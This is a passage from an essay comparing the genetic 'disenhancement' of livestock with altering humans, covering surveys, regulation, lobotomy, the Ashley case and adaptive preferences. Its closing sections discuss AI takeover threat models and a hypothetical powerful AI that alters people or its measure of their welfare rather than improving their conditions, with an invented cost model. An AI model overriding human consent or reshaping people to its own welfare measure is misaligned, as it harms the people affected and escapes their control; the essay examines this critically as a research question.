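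A good purpose doesn't make every change acceptable, though. Ryan and Weary told one group of people that making chickens blind would reduce harmful pecking and the need to trim beaks. Another group read about animals born unable to feel pain, fear or pleasure, and a third read about cultured meat. Both kinds of altered animal scored far below the midpoint of the scale.

| Technology | Survey | Average score (1–7) |
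|---|---|---|
| Hornless cattle, with dehorning explained | McConnachie and colleagues | 4.9 |
| Disease-resistant cattle | Ritter and colleagues | 4.5 |
| Hornless cattle | Ritter and colleagues | 3.7 |
| Cultured meat | Ryan and Weary | 3.7 |
| Animals with no feelings | Ryan and Weary | 2.6 |
| Blind chickens | Ryan and Weary | 2.5 |

The surveys asked different questions of different samples, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between responses to hornless cattle and to blind chickens is probably too large to be explained by wording.

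The blind chickens and the animals without feelings got almost the same score, even though only the blind chickens could still suffer. So respondents don't seem to have judged the changes mainly by how much the animals could still suffer. One possible reason is that only 8.6% thought blindness would benefit the chickens, and even those people gave it an average score of only 3.0. Some respondents may also have imagined someone blinding sighted birds, although the researchers tried to make clear that the chicks would hatch blind.

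Many respondents objected to the farm. One suggested outlawing the "small, confined quarters", and another wrote, "Animals shouldn't have to change; people and their methods should." A third blamed mass production for the pecking but chose the blind chickens because the only alternative was the present system. People very rarely rejected both options when asked about cultured meat.

These answers support Schultz-Bergin's suggestion that people who reject disenhancement are comparing it with a better farm, but that may not be the whole explanation. One person could "completely see" the benefit of animals without feelings but still felt that creating them was very wrong. Ryan and Weary didn't tell people that the farm couldn't improve, so their survey can't show whether people would still object under that condition.

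Opposition might also fade once a product is on sale. People who thought blind chickens or animals without feelings were already on the market viewed them more favourably. Ryan and Weary suggest complacency as a reason, though some people may assume that anything on sale has passed an official check.

None of these surveys, and apparently no others, covered the animal Shriver proposed, which would feel pain without minding it and could still enjoy life. Gardner and Goldberg asked about an animal that felt no pain, and Ryan and Weary asked about one that felt nothing at all. People might well prefer Shriver's animal to Ryan and Weary's.

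### What has reached approval

Hornlessness is the edit that people like best, but it has had the most embarrassing history. Recombinetics, a company in Minnesota, used gene editing to produce two hornless dairy calves, born in 2015, and presented the work as a precise copy of a natural variant. In 2019 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) re-examined the animals' published genomes and found bacterial DNA that the company had missed, including genes for antibiotic resistance. This DNA came from the small loop of DNA that had carried the hornless gene into the cells. One of the bulls had by then fathered six calves at the University of California, Davis. All six were healthy and hornless, but four had inherited the bacterial DNA. A plan to breed the cattle in Brazil collapsed.

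There is no evidence that the extra DNA hurt the cattle, but the case shows that a developer can overlook a large mistake even when the edit's intended result is easy to see on a calf's head. An edit meant to change how a pig feels would be far harder to check. Breeders can also produce hornless cattle without gene editing by spreading the natural gene through ordinary crossing, though this takes longer.

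Edits for disease resistance have got further with regulators. In April 2025 the FDA approved pigs from the breeding company PIC that resist porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS). The edit removes part of CD163, a protein the virus needs to infect the pig's cells. A resistant pig is less likely to become ill, but presumably suffers as much as any other pig when it does. The US has also cleared the heat-tolerant cattle and the pigs meant for people with meat allergies.

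The Food Standards Agency's *Precision breeding* stated in mid-2026 that no crops or animals produced by this kind of gene editing were authorised for sale as food or feed in the UK.

No one appears to have asked a regulator to approve livestock with reduced affective pain. The Far Out Initiative's plan to give farm animals Jo Cameron's mutations perhaps came closest, but the company dropped it in May 2026. So regulators haven't had to decide whether such an animal is acceptable, and existing rules give only a rough idea of how they would decide.

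### England's welfare declaration

In England, the *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023* covers organisms, including animals, whose edits could also have arisen through traditional breeding or natural mutation. To market an edited vertebrate, a developer must declare that they don't expect the edited trait to harm the health or welfare of the animal or its descendants. An official advisory body is meant to assess the application, and the government can require later monitoring.

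This is close to Rollin's rule that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock. A hornless calf should pass easily. A pig that doesn't mind pain might pass too, because her developer could sincerely say that the trait makes her suffer less. If a farmer then packed her more tightly into a barn, the developer could argue that the crowding, not the trait, had harmed her. So this kind of welfare test doesn't by itself protect an animal's capacity to mind what happens to her.

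Ministers could close this gap. Section 25 of the *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023* lets them specify, by regulation, when a trait does or doesn't count as adversely affecting welfare. They could specify, for example, that losing sight or no longer finding pain unpleasant always counts.

But the part of the law that covers animals has not yet taken effect. When Parliament passed the Act, the animal charity RSPCA complained that ministers had gone ahead before identifying essential safeguards, according to a statement carried by Veterinary Practice. In late 2025, FarmingUK's *Precision Breeding Act ushers in new era for British farmers, say MPs* reported that the livestock provisions still needed secondary legislation and that the government faced calls to publish a timetable. Supporters wanted pigs and poultry that resist disease, while welfare groups warned that such animals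 could encourage more intensive farming.

*Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported in October that a legal challenge would return to the High Court in November and could force changes to England's gene-editing rules. The Act's new category applies only in England, and the rest of the UK still treats these animals as genetically modified organisms.

US rules for laboratory animals come closer to rewarding the removal of pain. As Gardner explained in the American Anti-Vivisection Society magazine, the Animal Welfare Act requires scientists to minimise pain and distress, and how much justification an experiment needs depends mostly on how much pain it causes. Experiments on animals that felt no pain could presumably pass review more easily, although the Act doesn't define distress and the animals might still experience a lot of it. The Act also excludes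 mice and rats bred for research, which are the animals most likely to be engineered this way.

### Dignity in Swiss law

Swiss law protects animals' dignity as well as protecting them from suffering. Philosophers have struggled to defend the idea that an animal can lose its dignity without noticing. Ryan and Weary, citing the legal scholar Gieri Bolliger, list humiliation, "excessive instrumentalisation" and substantial interference with an animal's appearance or abilities among the violations of dignity. Such treatment can still be lawful if weightier interests justify it.

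On this approach, the law requires a justification for blinding a hen even if she is perfectly content, because it takes away an ability. Removing a pig's capacity to mind pain probably needs one too. So does producing a hornless calf, because it changes her appearance, even though it removes a cause of harm. The calf's case would differ only when someone weighed the interests on each side, and the change would be much easier to justify.

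In practice, the principle of animal dignity does little to protect horns. Swiss farmers may still dehorn calves under anaesthetic, and in 2018 voters rejected a proposal to subsidise farmers who let their animals keep their horns. Swiss gene technology law restricts edited livestock more directly, allowing engineered vertebrates only for research and medicine.

### The Nuffield Council's two tests

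The clearest institutional rejection of disenhancement comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an advisory body whose recommendations have no legal force. *Genome editing and farmed animal breeding* (2021) opposed using gene editing to fit animals to conditions that could never give them a life worth living. It also called much of current farming ethically unacceptable and wanted the same standards to apply to every breeding technology. The working group included people from both the National Farmers' Union and Compassion in World Farming, and all of them agreed to the text.

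The foreword, by the philosopher John Dupré, gives the example of pigs so crowded and bored that they chew each other's tails. Dupré writes that the answer isn't to breed pigs without tails, or pigs "so docile as not to be bothered by boredom". Only the second change would reduce a pig's capacity to mind her conditions, but the council rejects both because the pigs would still live in a crowded, boring pen.

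In a July 2025 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended enforceable standards under which breeders should neither enhance traits merely so that animals can better endure poor welfare nor diminish animals' inherent capacities for enjoyment.

The second test protects the capacity to enjoy things, but not the capacity to suffer. A blind hen might fail it because she pecks and forages less. Shriver's pig could pass it if she enjoyed her life as much as other pigs do. Monsó and Hintze's Wilbur, who has no bad feelings, would fail only if they are right that losing bad feelings also spoils some good ones.

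Shriver's pig would more likely fail the first test, at least on an intensive farm, because the purpose of altering her is to make life there easier to bear. The same pig might pass both tests if she lived on a good farm and was altered to spare her the pain of illness and injury. A disease-resistant pig could fail the first test if the breeder's only aim was to keep more pigs in a shed. So the council's line depends mostly on the conditions the animal is meant to live in and the breeder's reason for changing her, and a regulator would find that reason hard to check.

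## Does the argument carry over to human beings?

Thompson argued in 2008 that blind chickens raise a puzzle about altering any being that can feel, human or not. The main reason for altering a hen is to reduce her suffering, and that reason carries over to people, whose suffering presumably matters at least as much. But this doesn't mean we should treat people and hens alike, because most adults can refuse an alteration, have plans it might ruin, and care about keeping their abilities. Some or all of these differences don't apply to young children, some disabled people and people who don't exist yet.

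Thompson also likened disenhancement to "offering assembly line workers an aspirin in lieu of better working conditions", a remark quoted in Valerie Racine's commentary on *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*. This makes disenhancement look milder than it is. A worker can refuse the aspirin, it wears off by evening, and she can still go on strike. A closer equivalent to a pig that doesn't mind pain would be a worker whose brain the factory had permanently altered when she was an infant, so that the heat and noise never bothered her.

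### Living people and future people

An alteration can make a living person better or worse off, which is rarely true of a hen bred to be different. The breeder of a blind hen may be able to cite the non-identity problem to argue that he didn't harm her, but a surgeon who blinds a man can't, because the same man could have kept his sight.

Designing future people is more like breeding. Suppose two parents want a short child. They could have several embryos tested and choose one likely to grow into a short adult, or have a child and give him hormones to stop his growth early. A boy given hormones can complain that he would otherwise have been taller, but a boy chosen as an embryo can't say this, because his parents would otherwise have had a different child.

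Murphy and Kabasenche call the idea of a harm that befalls nobody in particular "vacuous", and object to the breeder's motives instead. This position is harder to accept when applied to people. If a government paid clinics to implant only embryos likely to become docile adults, and these adults all enjoyed their lives, none of them would be worse off than they could have been. If the officials acted out of kindness, their motives wouldn't be bad either. Anyone who still objected would have to say that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, or that something besides welfare matters.

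The human equivalent of a microcephalic lump raises the same difficulty. Racine (2016), who wrote the teaching case about the student Jonathan, asks readers to compare relieving the pain of people with degenerative illnesses with creating humans who can't feel anything to supply organs. The sick people would benefit. The humans created for their organs would be neither better nor worse off, since they would never experience anything, but most people would probably find creating them much more disturbing.

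### Refusing, planning and caring about one's abilities

A pig can squeal and struggle, but nobody can explain gene editing to her and ask what she thinks. Most adults can understand a proposal, ask about the risks and say no. Their answer is good evidence about their welfare, because a person usually knows better than a stranger what she would miss. Their answer also has authority apart from its value as evidence. Doctors generally may not force treatment on a competent adult, even when it would help her.

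People also have plans that last for decades and values that explain them. A nurse might be trying to open a clinic because she can't bear to see patients die of treatable diseases. If a drug stopped these deaths from upsetting her, she would feel better but might lose her reason to open the clinic. She might be grateful afterwards, but gratitude caused by the drug is poor evidence that giving it to her was right.

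The biggest difference between people and farm animals may be that people care about their own capacities, including painful ones. Integrity and dignity seemed weak reasons not to alter a pig because a pig doesn't care about them, so they fail the resonance constraint. But a widow may very much want to remain able to grieve for her husband, and if she does, keeping that ability meets the constraint.

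However, this protection would be easy to get round. Someone who wanted to remove the widow's grief could first remove her wish to keep it. The test is only useful if it refers to what she cared about before anyone altered her. That solution isn't available for a person designed from conception, who has no earlier self to consult.

### Lobotomy

Doctors have already removed capacities from people in order to relieve distress, and Murphy and Kabasenche treat lobotomy as a warning. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation, which cut connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain, in 1935. Porfyri and Tarantili (2025) relate in *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* that Moniz reported complete remission in 35% of the first twenty patients, mild improvement in another 35% and no improvement in the rest. In 1936 Walter Freeman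 and James Watts performed the first lobotomy in the US, on Alice Hammatt, who had depression. The operation was counted a success, although six days later she was disoriented and agitated and had trouble with language.

Murphy and Kabasenche say that about 60,000 Americans had the surgery between 1936 and 1956, and the magazine Proto (2015) gives the same number as one estimate. *Book announcement history of Danish lobotomy* (2010) puts the US total at about 20,000 from 1939 to 1956, so the true number is uncertain. The announcement also counts more than 4,000 operations in Denmark, about one for every thousand Danes.

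About 60% of the American patients were women, although the state hospitals held more men. Of Freeman's first twenty patients, 17 were women. Psychiatrists believed that a woman could return to domestic life after the operation more easily than a man could return to a career.

Most people today condemn lobotomy, but it isn't obvious which of its faults best explains why. Many patients hadn't given meaningful consent, many lost important abilities, and the operation often served other people's interests. We can compare these explanations by imagining one fault corrected at a time.

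The psychiatrist Peter Breggin emphasised the lack of informed consent to lobotomy. Murphy and Kabasenche doubt this explanation, because people ill enough to be considered for the operation probably couldn't have consented to anything. That seems overstated, since many people with depression can make decisions about their treatment. But the lack of consent can't be the whole explanation. If every patient had consented and the results had been the same, lobotomy would still have been a medical disaster. Surgeons also operate on unconscious accident victims without consent, and hardly anyone condemns this.

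Lobotomy spread partly because it served the interests of people other than the patients. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a review of Elliot Valenstein's history of the operation, lists six causes, including desperate families, ambitious doctors, and the cost of care in overcrowded state hospitals. According to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, Freeman and Watts cautioned that doctors should operate only on patients with severe symptoms that had resisted other treatment, but the operation came to be used indiscriminately. Yet a drug that cured the same patients would also have emptied the wards, and nobody would have objected to it for that reason.

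The capacities that patients lost best explain the condemnation. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists apathy, loss of will, loss of control over social behaviour, and difficulty with planning. One writer quoted in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, thought every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". An operation that relieved a willing patient's agitation without these losses would have been welcome, even if it also saved the hospital money. Hospitals' interests help explain why doctors overlooked the losses, and inflicting them without consent was a further wrong.

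None of this refutes the welfare-only view. As Murphy and Kabasenche point out, many good experiences also depend on the frontal lobes, so a hedonist can condemn lobotomy for destroying more happiness than it made possible. A better test would be an operation that reliably left people placid and cheerful but unable to plan their lives. Many people would refuse it, which suggests they care about more than how they would feel afterwards.

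Lobotomy also shows how a poor measure can make a harmful treatment look successful. *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, a follow-up of 3,000 patients, reports that about 70% of those with schizophrenia, 80% with mood disorders and 90% with neuroses were "functioning outside of the hospital" five to ten years after a prefrontal lobotomy. But someone who had lost all initiative might be easy to look after at home, and would then count as a success. The rate was twice as high among private patients as among state hospital patients, which may reflect their families and money as well as the surgery.

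### The Ashley case

The case of a girl known publicly as Ashley is harder to judge, because the people who altered her had thought carefully about her interests and may have helped her. She has a severe brain condition and can't walk, talk, sit up or roll over. Her doctors expected that she would never develop mentally beyond the level of a three-month-old. In 2004, when she was six and starting puberty, surgeons in Seattle removed her uterus and breast buds. She also received high doses of oestrogen, which were expected to limit her adult height to 4 feet 5 inches.

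Her parents said her biggest problems were discomfort and boredom. If she stayed small, one person could lift her, and she could more easily join in meals and car trips. They wanted the surgery to spare her menstrual pain and the discomfort of large breasts. Unlike lobotomy, these treatments were not meant to reduce her ability to think or feel.

*Disability*, a philosophical paper, defends a "welfarist" account in which a disability is roughly a trait that lowers someone's wellbeing in her circumstances. On this account, if the parents were right about the effects, the treatment enhanced Ashley instead of disabling her further. By the same reasoning, a blind hen in a crowded barn could count as enhanced. Both conclusions depend on whether the predicted benefit is real and whether the circumstances have to stay as they are.

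Douglas Diekema, the main ethics consultant on the case, still defends the decision in *Ashley Revisited*, an editorial published twenty years after the original report. He stresses that doing nothing would also have had consequences for Ashley. The hospital's ethics committee considered each procedure separately, and one of its members used a wheelchair. Ashley is now 28 and lives at home. Her parents say that she is thriving and that they are grateful they can still carry her.

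Disability organisations strongly disagreed. The Arc's *Statement on "The Ashley X Treatment"* (2007) rejected the idea that loving parents may authorise irreversible surgery "primarily for their own convenience or comfort". The parents denied this motive, but their interests and Ashley's were hard to separate, because her comfort depended on how easily they could care for her. The National Disability Rights Network's *Devaluing People with Disabilities* (2012) also objected to the argument that the treatment did no harm because Ashley couldn't know what she had lost.

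The closest parallel to the livestock debate comes from *Modify the system not the person*, a 2007 statement by DREDF, a disability rights group in California. It calls for home care workers, adapted wheelchairs and mechanical lifts, and says that if the support system is inadequate, everyone has a duty to fix it instead of modifying people to "fit" it. This is a good answer for a legislator but less helpful to parents who have asked for more support and not received it, since they didn't design the system and their child is growing. Their position is more like that of the scientist who has no control over the barns than that of the company that owns them.

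Ashley couldn't consent to being sterilised, so Washington law required a court order in place of her consent. According to the Washington Protection & Advocacy System's *Investigative Report Regarding the "Ashley Treatment"* (2007), the court must hold an adversarial hearing in which a disinterested person represents the child, and must find, among other things, that less drastic methods won't work. The ethics committee told the parents to seek a court review. Their lawyer then wrote a letter saying they didn't need a court order, and the surgeon mistook it for the review. The hospital later admitted that the hysterectomy had broken state law.

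A hearing would have made someone argue her side, which is especially important when the people making the decision are also the carers, though it wouldn't have settled whether the treatment was good for her. NCIL (2007), a disability organisation, warned that ethics committees tend to underestimate disabled people's quality of life. Diekema acknowledges that because doctors judge mental capacity mainly by what a person can express, they may wrongly assume that someone who can't speak or move has no preferences.

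Better evidence could have narrowed the disagreement, but hardly anyone collected it. At least several hundred children have apparently had their growth limited since Ashley, and according to Diekema, controversy and legal threats drove the practice underground. In *Growth Attenuation*, a statement adopted in May 2026, the professional association AAIDD says it knows of no studies tracking the outcomes and opposes the treatment as "an inappropriate medical solution for a societal problem". Ashley's parents know her better than anyone, but their report can't show whether other children benefited or would have done as well with a lift and more help at home.

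### Abolishing suffering

David Pearce, the philosopher who inspired the Far Out Initiative, proposes a much larger change. In his 1995 online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he argues that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering in humans and other animals. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. He expects that people would still learn and make choices by responding to these differences, which he calls gradients of well-being.

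This is more attractive than a pill that makes people placid because it leaves a person's preferences in the same order. Suppose a woman's mood, on an invented scale, is −6 when she is lonely and +6 when she is with friends. After the change, it might be +2 and +8, so she would still prefer being with her friends and have a reason to call them. Pearce also emphasises free choice. Adults could decide for themselves, and parents would choose genes that make their children more likely to be happy.

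But even if people's preferences stayed in the same order, raising their moods would make bad conditions feel less urgent. A neglected person at +2 would still prefer company, but anyone who had promised only to keep her mood above zero could consider that promise kept. She might also put up with neglect for longer. Pearce could reply that people at +2 may have more energy to improve their lives than people at −6. That may well be true of someone who is depressed now, because depression often makes people less able to act. There is less reason to expect a healthy person with a normal range of moods to gain energy in this way.

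Children couldn't consent to the genetic changes Pearce proposes, but they don't consent to their genes now either. Pearce points out that every ordinary conception is an untested genetic experiment. This answers the objection that parents must never impose genes on a child. It doesn't show that every way of choosing genes is equally acceptable, since parents could try to protect a child from severe pain or to produce one who will never complain.

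### Altering people to protect the climate

*Human Engineering and Climate Change* (Liao, Sandberg and Roache, 2012) suggests altering people so that they do less damage to the climate. Its proposals include a skin patch that makes red meat unpleasant to eat, and drugs such as oxytocin to make people more altruistic and willing to cooperate. It also suggests improving people's cognitive abilities, partly in the hope that they would have fewer children.

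Liao and colleagues' most notorious idea is to make people smaller, by selecting embryos, giving children hormones or reducing birth size. They calculate that cutting average US height by 15 centimetres would reduce body mass by 23% for men and 25% for women, and the energy their bodies use at rest by 15% and 18%. They argue only that the idea deserves consideration, not that anyone ought to do it. They assume that changing behaviour and taxing emissions won't be enough, much as Shriver assumes that too few people will give up meat.

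The meat patch is the easiest of these ideas to defend. Someone who wants to stop eating beef but lacks the willpower could use it to pursue her own goal, so she would be both the benefactor and the person altered. Livestock have nothing equivalent. Liao and colleagues also briefly mention making people more resistant to heat and less in need of food and water. That is much closer to breeding heat-tolerant cattle, because it adapts people to worse conditions.

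They argue that smaller bodies could even increase freedom. If a government gave each family a fixed emissions allowance large enough for two ordinary children, a family might be able to have three small ones. But three children would fit the allowance only if each caused a third less emissions, and the 15-centimetre reduction cuts resting energy use by only 15% to 18%. Much of a person's emissions also depends on heating, travel and shopping rather than body size. To have a third child, a family would need to have far smaller children or cut emissions in other ways.

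The burden and the benefit also fall on different people. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* treats the choice to become smaller as a collective action problem, because each person gains if everyone else does it, but one person's sacrifice makes almost no difference to the climate. It argues that the scheme would have to be mandatory to avoid this problem, but Liao and colleagues reject compulsion. The paper doesn't recommend compulsion either, but says that if governments did impose such changes, reversible ones would be preferable.

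The same problem arises for parents. Liao and colleagues suggest that parents might have a right to use even a controversial change if it would promote the child's well-being on the whole. But they cite evidence that taller people have more successful careers. A boy made shorter for the climate would bear that disadvantage, while his smaller body would do almost nothing to protect him from climate change. His parents would struggle to justify the change under the test Liao and colleagues propose.

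### What consent changes

When people can consent to an alteration, they weigh its benefits and drawbacks for their own lives, whereas an animal breeder has to guess on the animal's behalf. A violinist may reject a painkiller that slightly numbs her fingers, while someone else with the same pain gladly takes it, and both may be right. Those who expect to lose too much from an alteration can decline it. If the effects are reversible, people can also try it and change their minds.

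How free a choice is depends partly on the alternatives. Liao and colleagues imagine using tax breaks or subsidised health care to encourage people to accept alterations, and acknowledge that disadvantaged people might be unable to refuse. They suggest withholding the incentive from anyone who would end up disablingly short. That would limit the physical harm, but a poor family that still qualified would face pressure that a rich family could ignore. Paying people to accept an alteration is much less troubling when they already have health care.

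One person's consent can also weaken someone else's position. Suppose a warehouse is too hot and the owner offers a free drug that stops workers from minding the heat. If nine out of ten accept, the owner has less reason to install cooling, and the tenth worker may have to take the drug or find another job. Each worker who accepted may have chosen sensibly, but they might have done better by refusing together and demanding cooling. A benefactor that asks people one at a time, whether a company, a government or an AI, could miss this.

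Consent can also be a product of bad conditions. A woman who has never had a day off may sincerely say that she doesn't want one. A benefactor who respects her wishes would leave her as she is, or help her want even less.

### Contentment fitted to deprivation

Philosophers call wishes like hers adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that some grapes are sour, and stops wanting them, only because it can't reach them. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if their lack of options has already shaped those wants.

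The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. People who are always deprived may learn to enjoy small mercies, because constant disappointment would be hard to live with. One of Sen's examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although Sen considered widows an especially deprived group. The widows had probably come to expect less of their health.

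Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a village in southern India without reliable clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme taught them that their situation was bad and could improve. Nussbaum therefore judges people's situations partly by what they are actually able to do and be, including whether they can live in good health, and not only by how satisfied they are.

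Contentment is weak evidence about conditions when people would be content either way. Suppose you think there is an even chance that conditions in a village are acceptable, and that 90% of people would be content in acceptable conditions. If only 10% would be content in unacceptable conditions, meeting one contented villager should raise your estimate from 50% to 90%. If people adapt so well that 80% would be content even in unacceptable conditions, your estimate should rise only to about 53%. And if everyone takes a drug that makes them equally content in either case, you can't learn anything about the conditions from their contentment.

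The drugged villagers' contentment is still real, though. A hedonist can consistently say that the drug has given them something valuable, and that their feelings were never supposed to be evidence about anything else. But then the hedonist can't use their happiness to show that they have clean water, schools or a say in how the village is run. Anyone who thinks these things matter apart from how people feel about them has to check them directly.

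Some adaptation is also healthy. Nussbaum notes that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better for it. An athlete whose knees have worn out may learn to enjoy coaching, and it would be cruel to tell her that she can't really be happy because she used to want something else. Elster distinguished the unconscious adjustment of the fox in the fable of the sour grapes from deliberately changing one's own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend.

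Disabled people have a particular reason to resist that kind of judgement, since outsiders already tend to assume that their lives are worse than they are. If a man who uses a wheelchair says that he has a good life, it is sensible to believe him. But his satisfaction doesn't show that a building without a ramp is acceptable, because people can be right about how their lives feel and still be owed something better.

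Some facts help distinguish healthy from unhealthy adaptation, though not in every case. Adaptation is less worrying when nobody could remove the limitation, when the person helped change her own desires, and when she would keep the new desires if she had a real chance to live differently. It is more worrying when the people who benefit from her low expectations also caused them. Most proposals to alter livestock are worrying by these criteria, because people could change the housing instead, the animal has no say, and the producer may profit.

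### Livestock and humans compared

The table sets out how far the two cases resemble each other. The entries describe typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| | Livestock | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Would less suffering count in favour of the change? | Yes | Yes |
| Could someone change the conditions instead? | Usually | Often, though not always soon enough |
| Can the change make a particular individual better or worse off? | Rarely, if it comes through breeding | Yes for living people, but not through choosing between embryos |
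| Can the individual refuse? | She can struggle, but can't consider a proposal | Most adults can, but young children and some disabled people can't |
| Could the change ruin long-term plans? | Probably not | Yes, for most adults |
| Does the individual care about keeping the capacity itself? | There is little sign of it | Often |
| Does contentment after the change show that the conditions are acceptable? | No, if the change produced it | No, if the change produced it |
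| Who else may benefit? | Producers and consumers | Employers, carers, hospitals or the public |

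## Would an AI with some care for humans alter them rather than their conditions?

Farmers, doctors, parents and governments have limited power over those they try to help, but some AI researchers expect future AI systems to be able to do almost anything they like with humanity. These researchers disagree about what would happen if such a system cared slightly about people. AI models learn largely from human writing, so a powerful successor to today's models might pick up some concern for human welfare. But it might measure welfare in its own way. If it went by how people feel, for instance, it could raise that measure by improving their lives or by altering them so that the same lives felt better.

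### A little kindness

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no interest in people would kill them, because it could use the energy in sunlight and living things for its own ends. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that sparing people would use so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a faint preference either way would decide the matter. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would give the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people would willingly spend far more than that to preserve the environment.

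Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but doubted that it would leave them as they are. Humans who set out to preserve the environment might make deep changes to it, such as ending the suffering of wild animals. Soares wrote that an AI that treated people the same way would end up with a facsimile of humanity.

Christiano and Soares continued the argument in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whether weaker beings get what they actually want. People who care about cows in this way wouldn't be satisfied with "highly optimized cow-shaped objects". Soares doubted that humans are kind in this sense. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but if the same $5 could do so in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship, he would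 choose that instead. Such a benefactor would care about the fish but still change them to suit its own values.

Christiano answered that if the creatures really dislike the help, most people would try to help in some other way. He accepted that some utilitarians might, without reflection, help humanity in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. If he is right, the danger comes mostly from a benefactor with something like the welfare-only view. Human treatment of animals doesn't clearly show who is right, because we can't ask animals whether they want our help, whereas an AI could ask us.

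Oliver Habryka, another participant, expected an AI with some concern for human-like beings to take an idealised human as its reference point, rather than existing people. Such an AI might replace us with better-scoring people instead of altering us, as a breeder replaces one flock with another. None of the new people would be worse off for it.

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably have "some edits it wants to make", because preferences interfere with each other. Even people who want to preserve nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or arrange for parasitic larvae to anaesthetise the animals they eat alive. Changing the larvae in this way comes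 close to disenhancement, since the host would feel no pain but would still be eaten.

Yudkowsky and Soares call such scenarios "niche" in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, and say that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. On that estimate, there are much more likely to be survivors whom an AI might alter.

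Other writers have also used domestic animals to think about AI. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post, suggests that a dominant AI might breed people to be more useful or predictable, as people bred wolves into dogs. *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* uses factory farming to illustrate how helpless humans would be against a much more powerful AI. Neither compares the AI to someone who engineers farm animals for the animals' own good.

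That comparison is therefore an inference, and the livestock debate supports only a modest version of it. The debate shows that intelligent people who sincerely care about animals can conclude that altering them is the best available option, but not that caring agents usually act on that conclusion. Humans have had great power over livestock for thousands of years, and have mostly bred them for output rather than to reduce their suffering.

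### Three Worlds Collide

In his 2009 story *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky had already imagined kind and powerful beings who want to alter humanity. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die in agony. The Superhappies have eliminated pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they feel the suffering of other species as their own. They want to change both the humans and the Babyeaters, and they have the technology to do it.

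The Superhappies make humanity a fairly generous offer. Humans must give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In exchange, the Superhappies will learn to enjoy more complex pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour. When the human captain objects that people have chosen to keep their pain, the Superhappies' representative replies that this choice matters less to her species than to his. She adds that human children have never accepted any philosophy of suffering and, when hurt, only want the pain to stop.

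Her point about children is much better than her dismissal of adults' choices. A reader commenting on *Three Worlds Decide*, a later chapter, suggested a compromise in which pain would be off by default but people could switch it on. Children would still need another way to learn not to touch hot stoves. The compromise resembles Esvelt's proposal for livestock, except that the person who feels the pain would control the switch.

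The plan for the Babyeaters is closer to livestock engineering. The Superhappies propose to delay the children's self-awareness until after the age at which adults eat them. The children could still run away, scream and make simple spoken objections, but they wouldn't be aware enough to suffer. The Babyeaters could keep their custom, and their victims would be something like microcephalic lumps that can run. A reader of *The Super Happy People*, the chapter in which the Superhappies introduce themselves, independently suggested altering the children so that they wanted to be eaten or didn't suffer, which would make them like Douglas Adams's talking animal.

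The human crew also consider altering the Babyeater children so that they won't grow up wanting to eat their own young. Some of the same people are appalled when the Superhappies propose to alter humans. A defender of the crew could say that eating conscious children is far worse than feeling embarrassed, so altering the Babyeaters is easier to justify. The Superhappies would presumably agree that eating children is worse, but they see human suffering as an emergency too.

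The Superhappies are aliens, not AIs, so the story isn't evidence of how an AI would behave. It is useful because the effort required hardly affects their decision. They say they would send 65,536 ships to answer one suffering child. They want to alter people because they care a great deal about suffering and very little about whether people agree to be altered. Some readers said they would accept the offer. Another argued for refusing it, because the aliens' bafflement at human reluctance showed that they didn't understand people well enough to alter them safely. It seems sensible to check whether any benefactor understands why people might refuse its help.

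### When altering people is cheaper

An AI that cared much less than the Superhappies might alter people to save resources. Suppose it values each point of a person's welfare, as it measures welfare, at *v*. It then picks the option with the highest value of

$$vW - C$$

where *W* is the welfare gained and *C* is the cost. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Cost | Welfare gained | Value to the AI |
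|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve the person's conditions | 40 | 15 | 15*v* − 40 |
| Alter the person | 2 | 10 | 10*v* − 2 |
| Do both | 42 | 15 | 15*v* − 42 |

Doing both is never the best choice, because a person in good conditions has no distress left for the alteration to remove. The AI prefers altering the person to doing nothing when *v* is above 0.2. Better conditions give 5 more points than alteration but cost 38 more, so the AI prefers them to alteration only when *v* is above 7.6.

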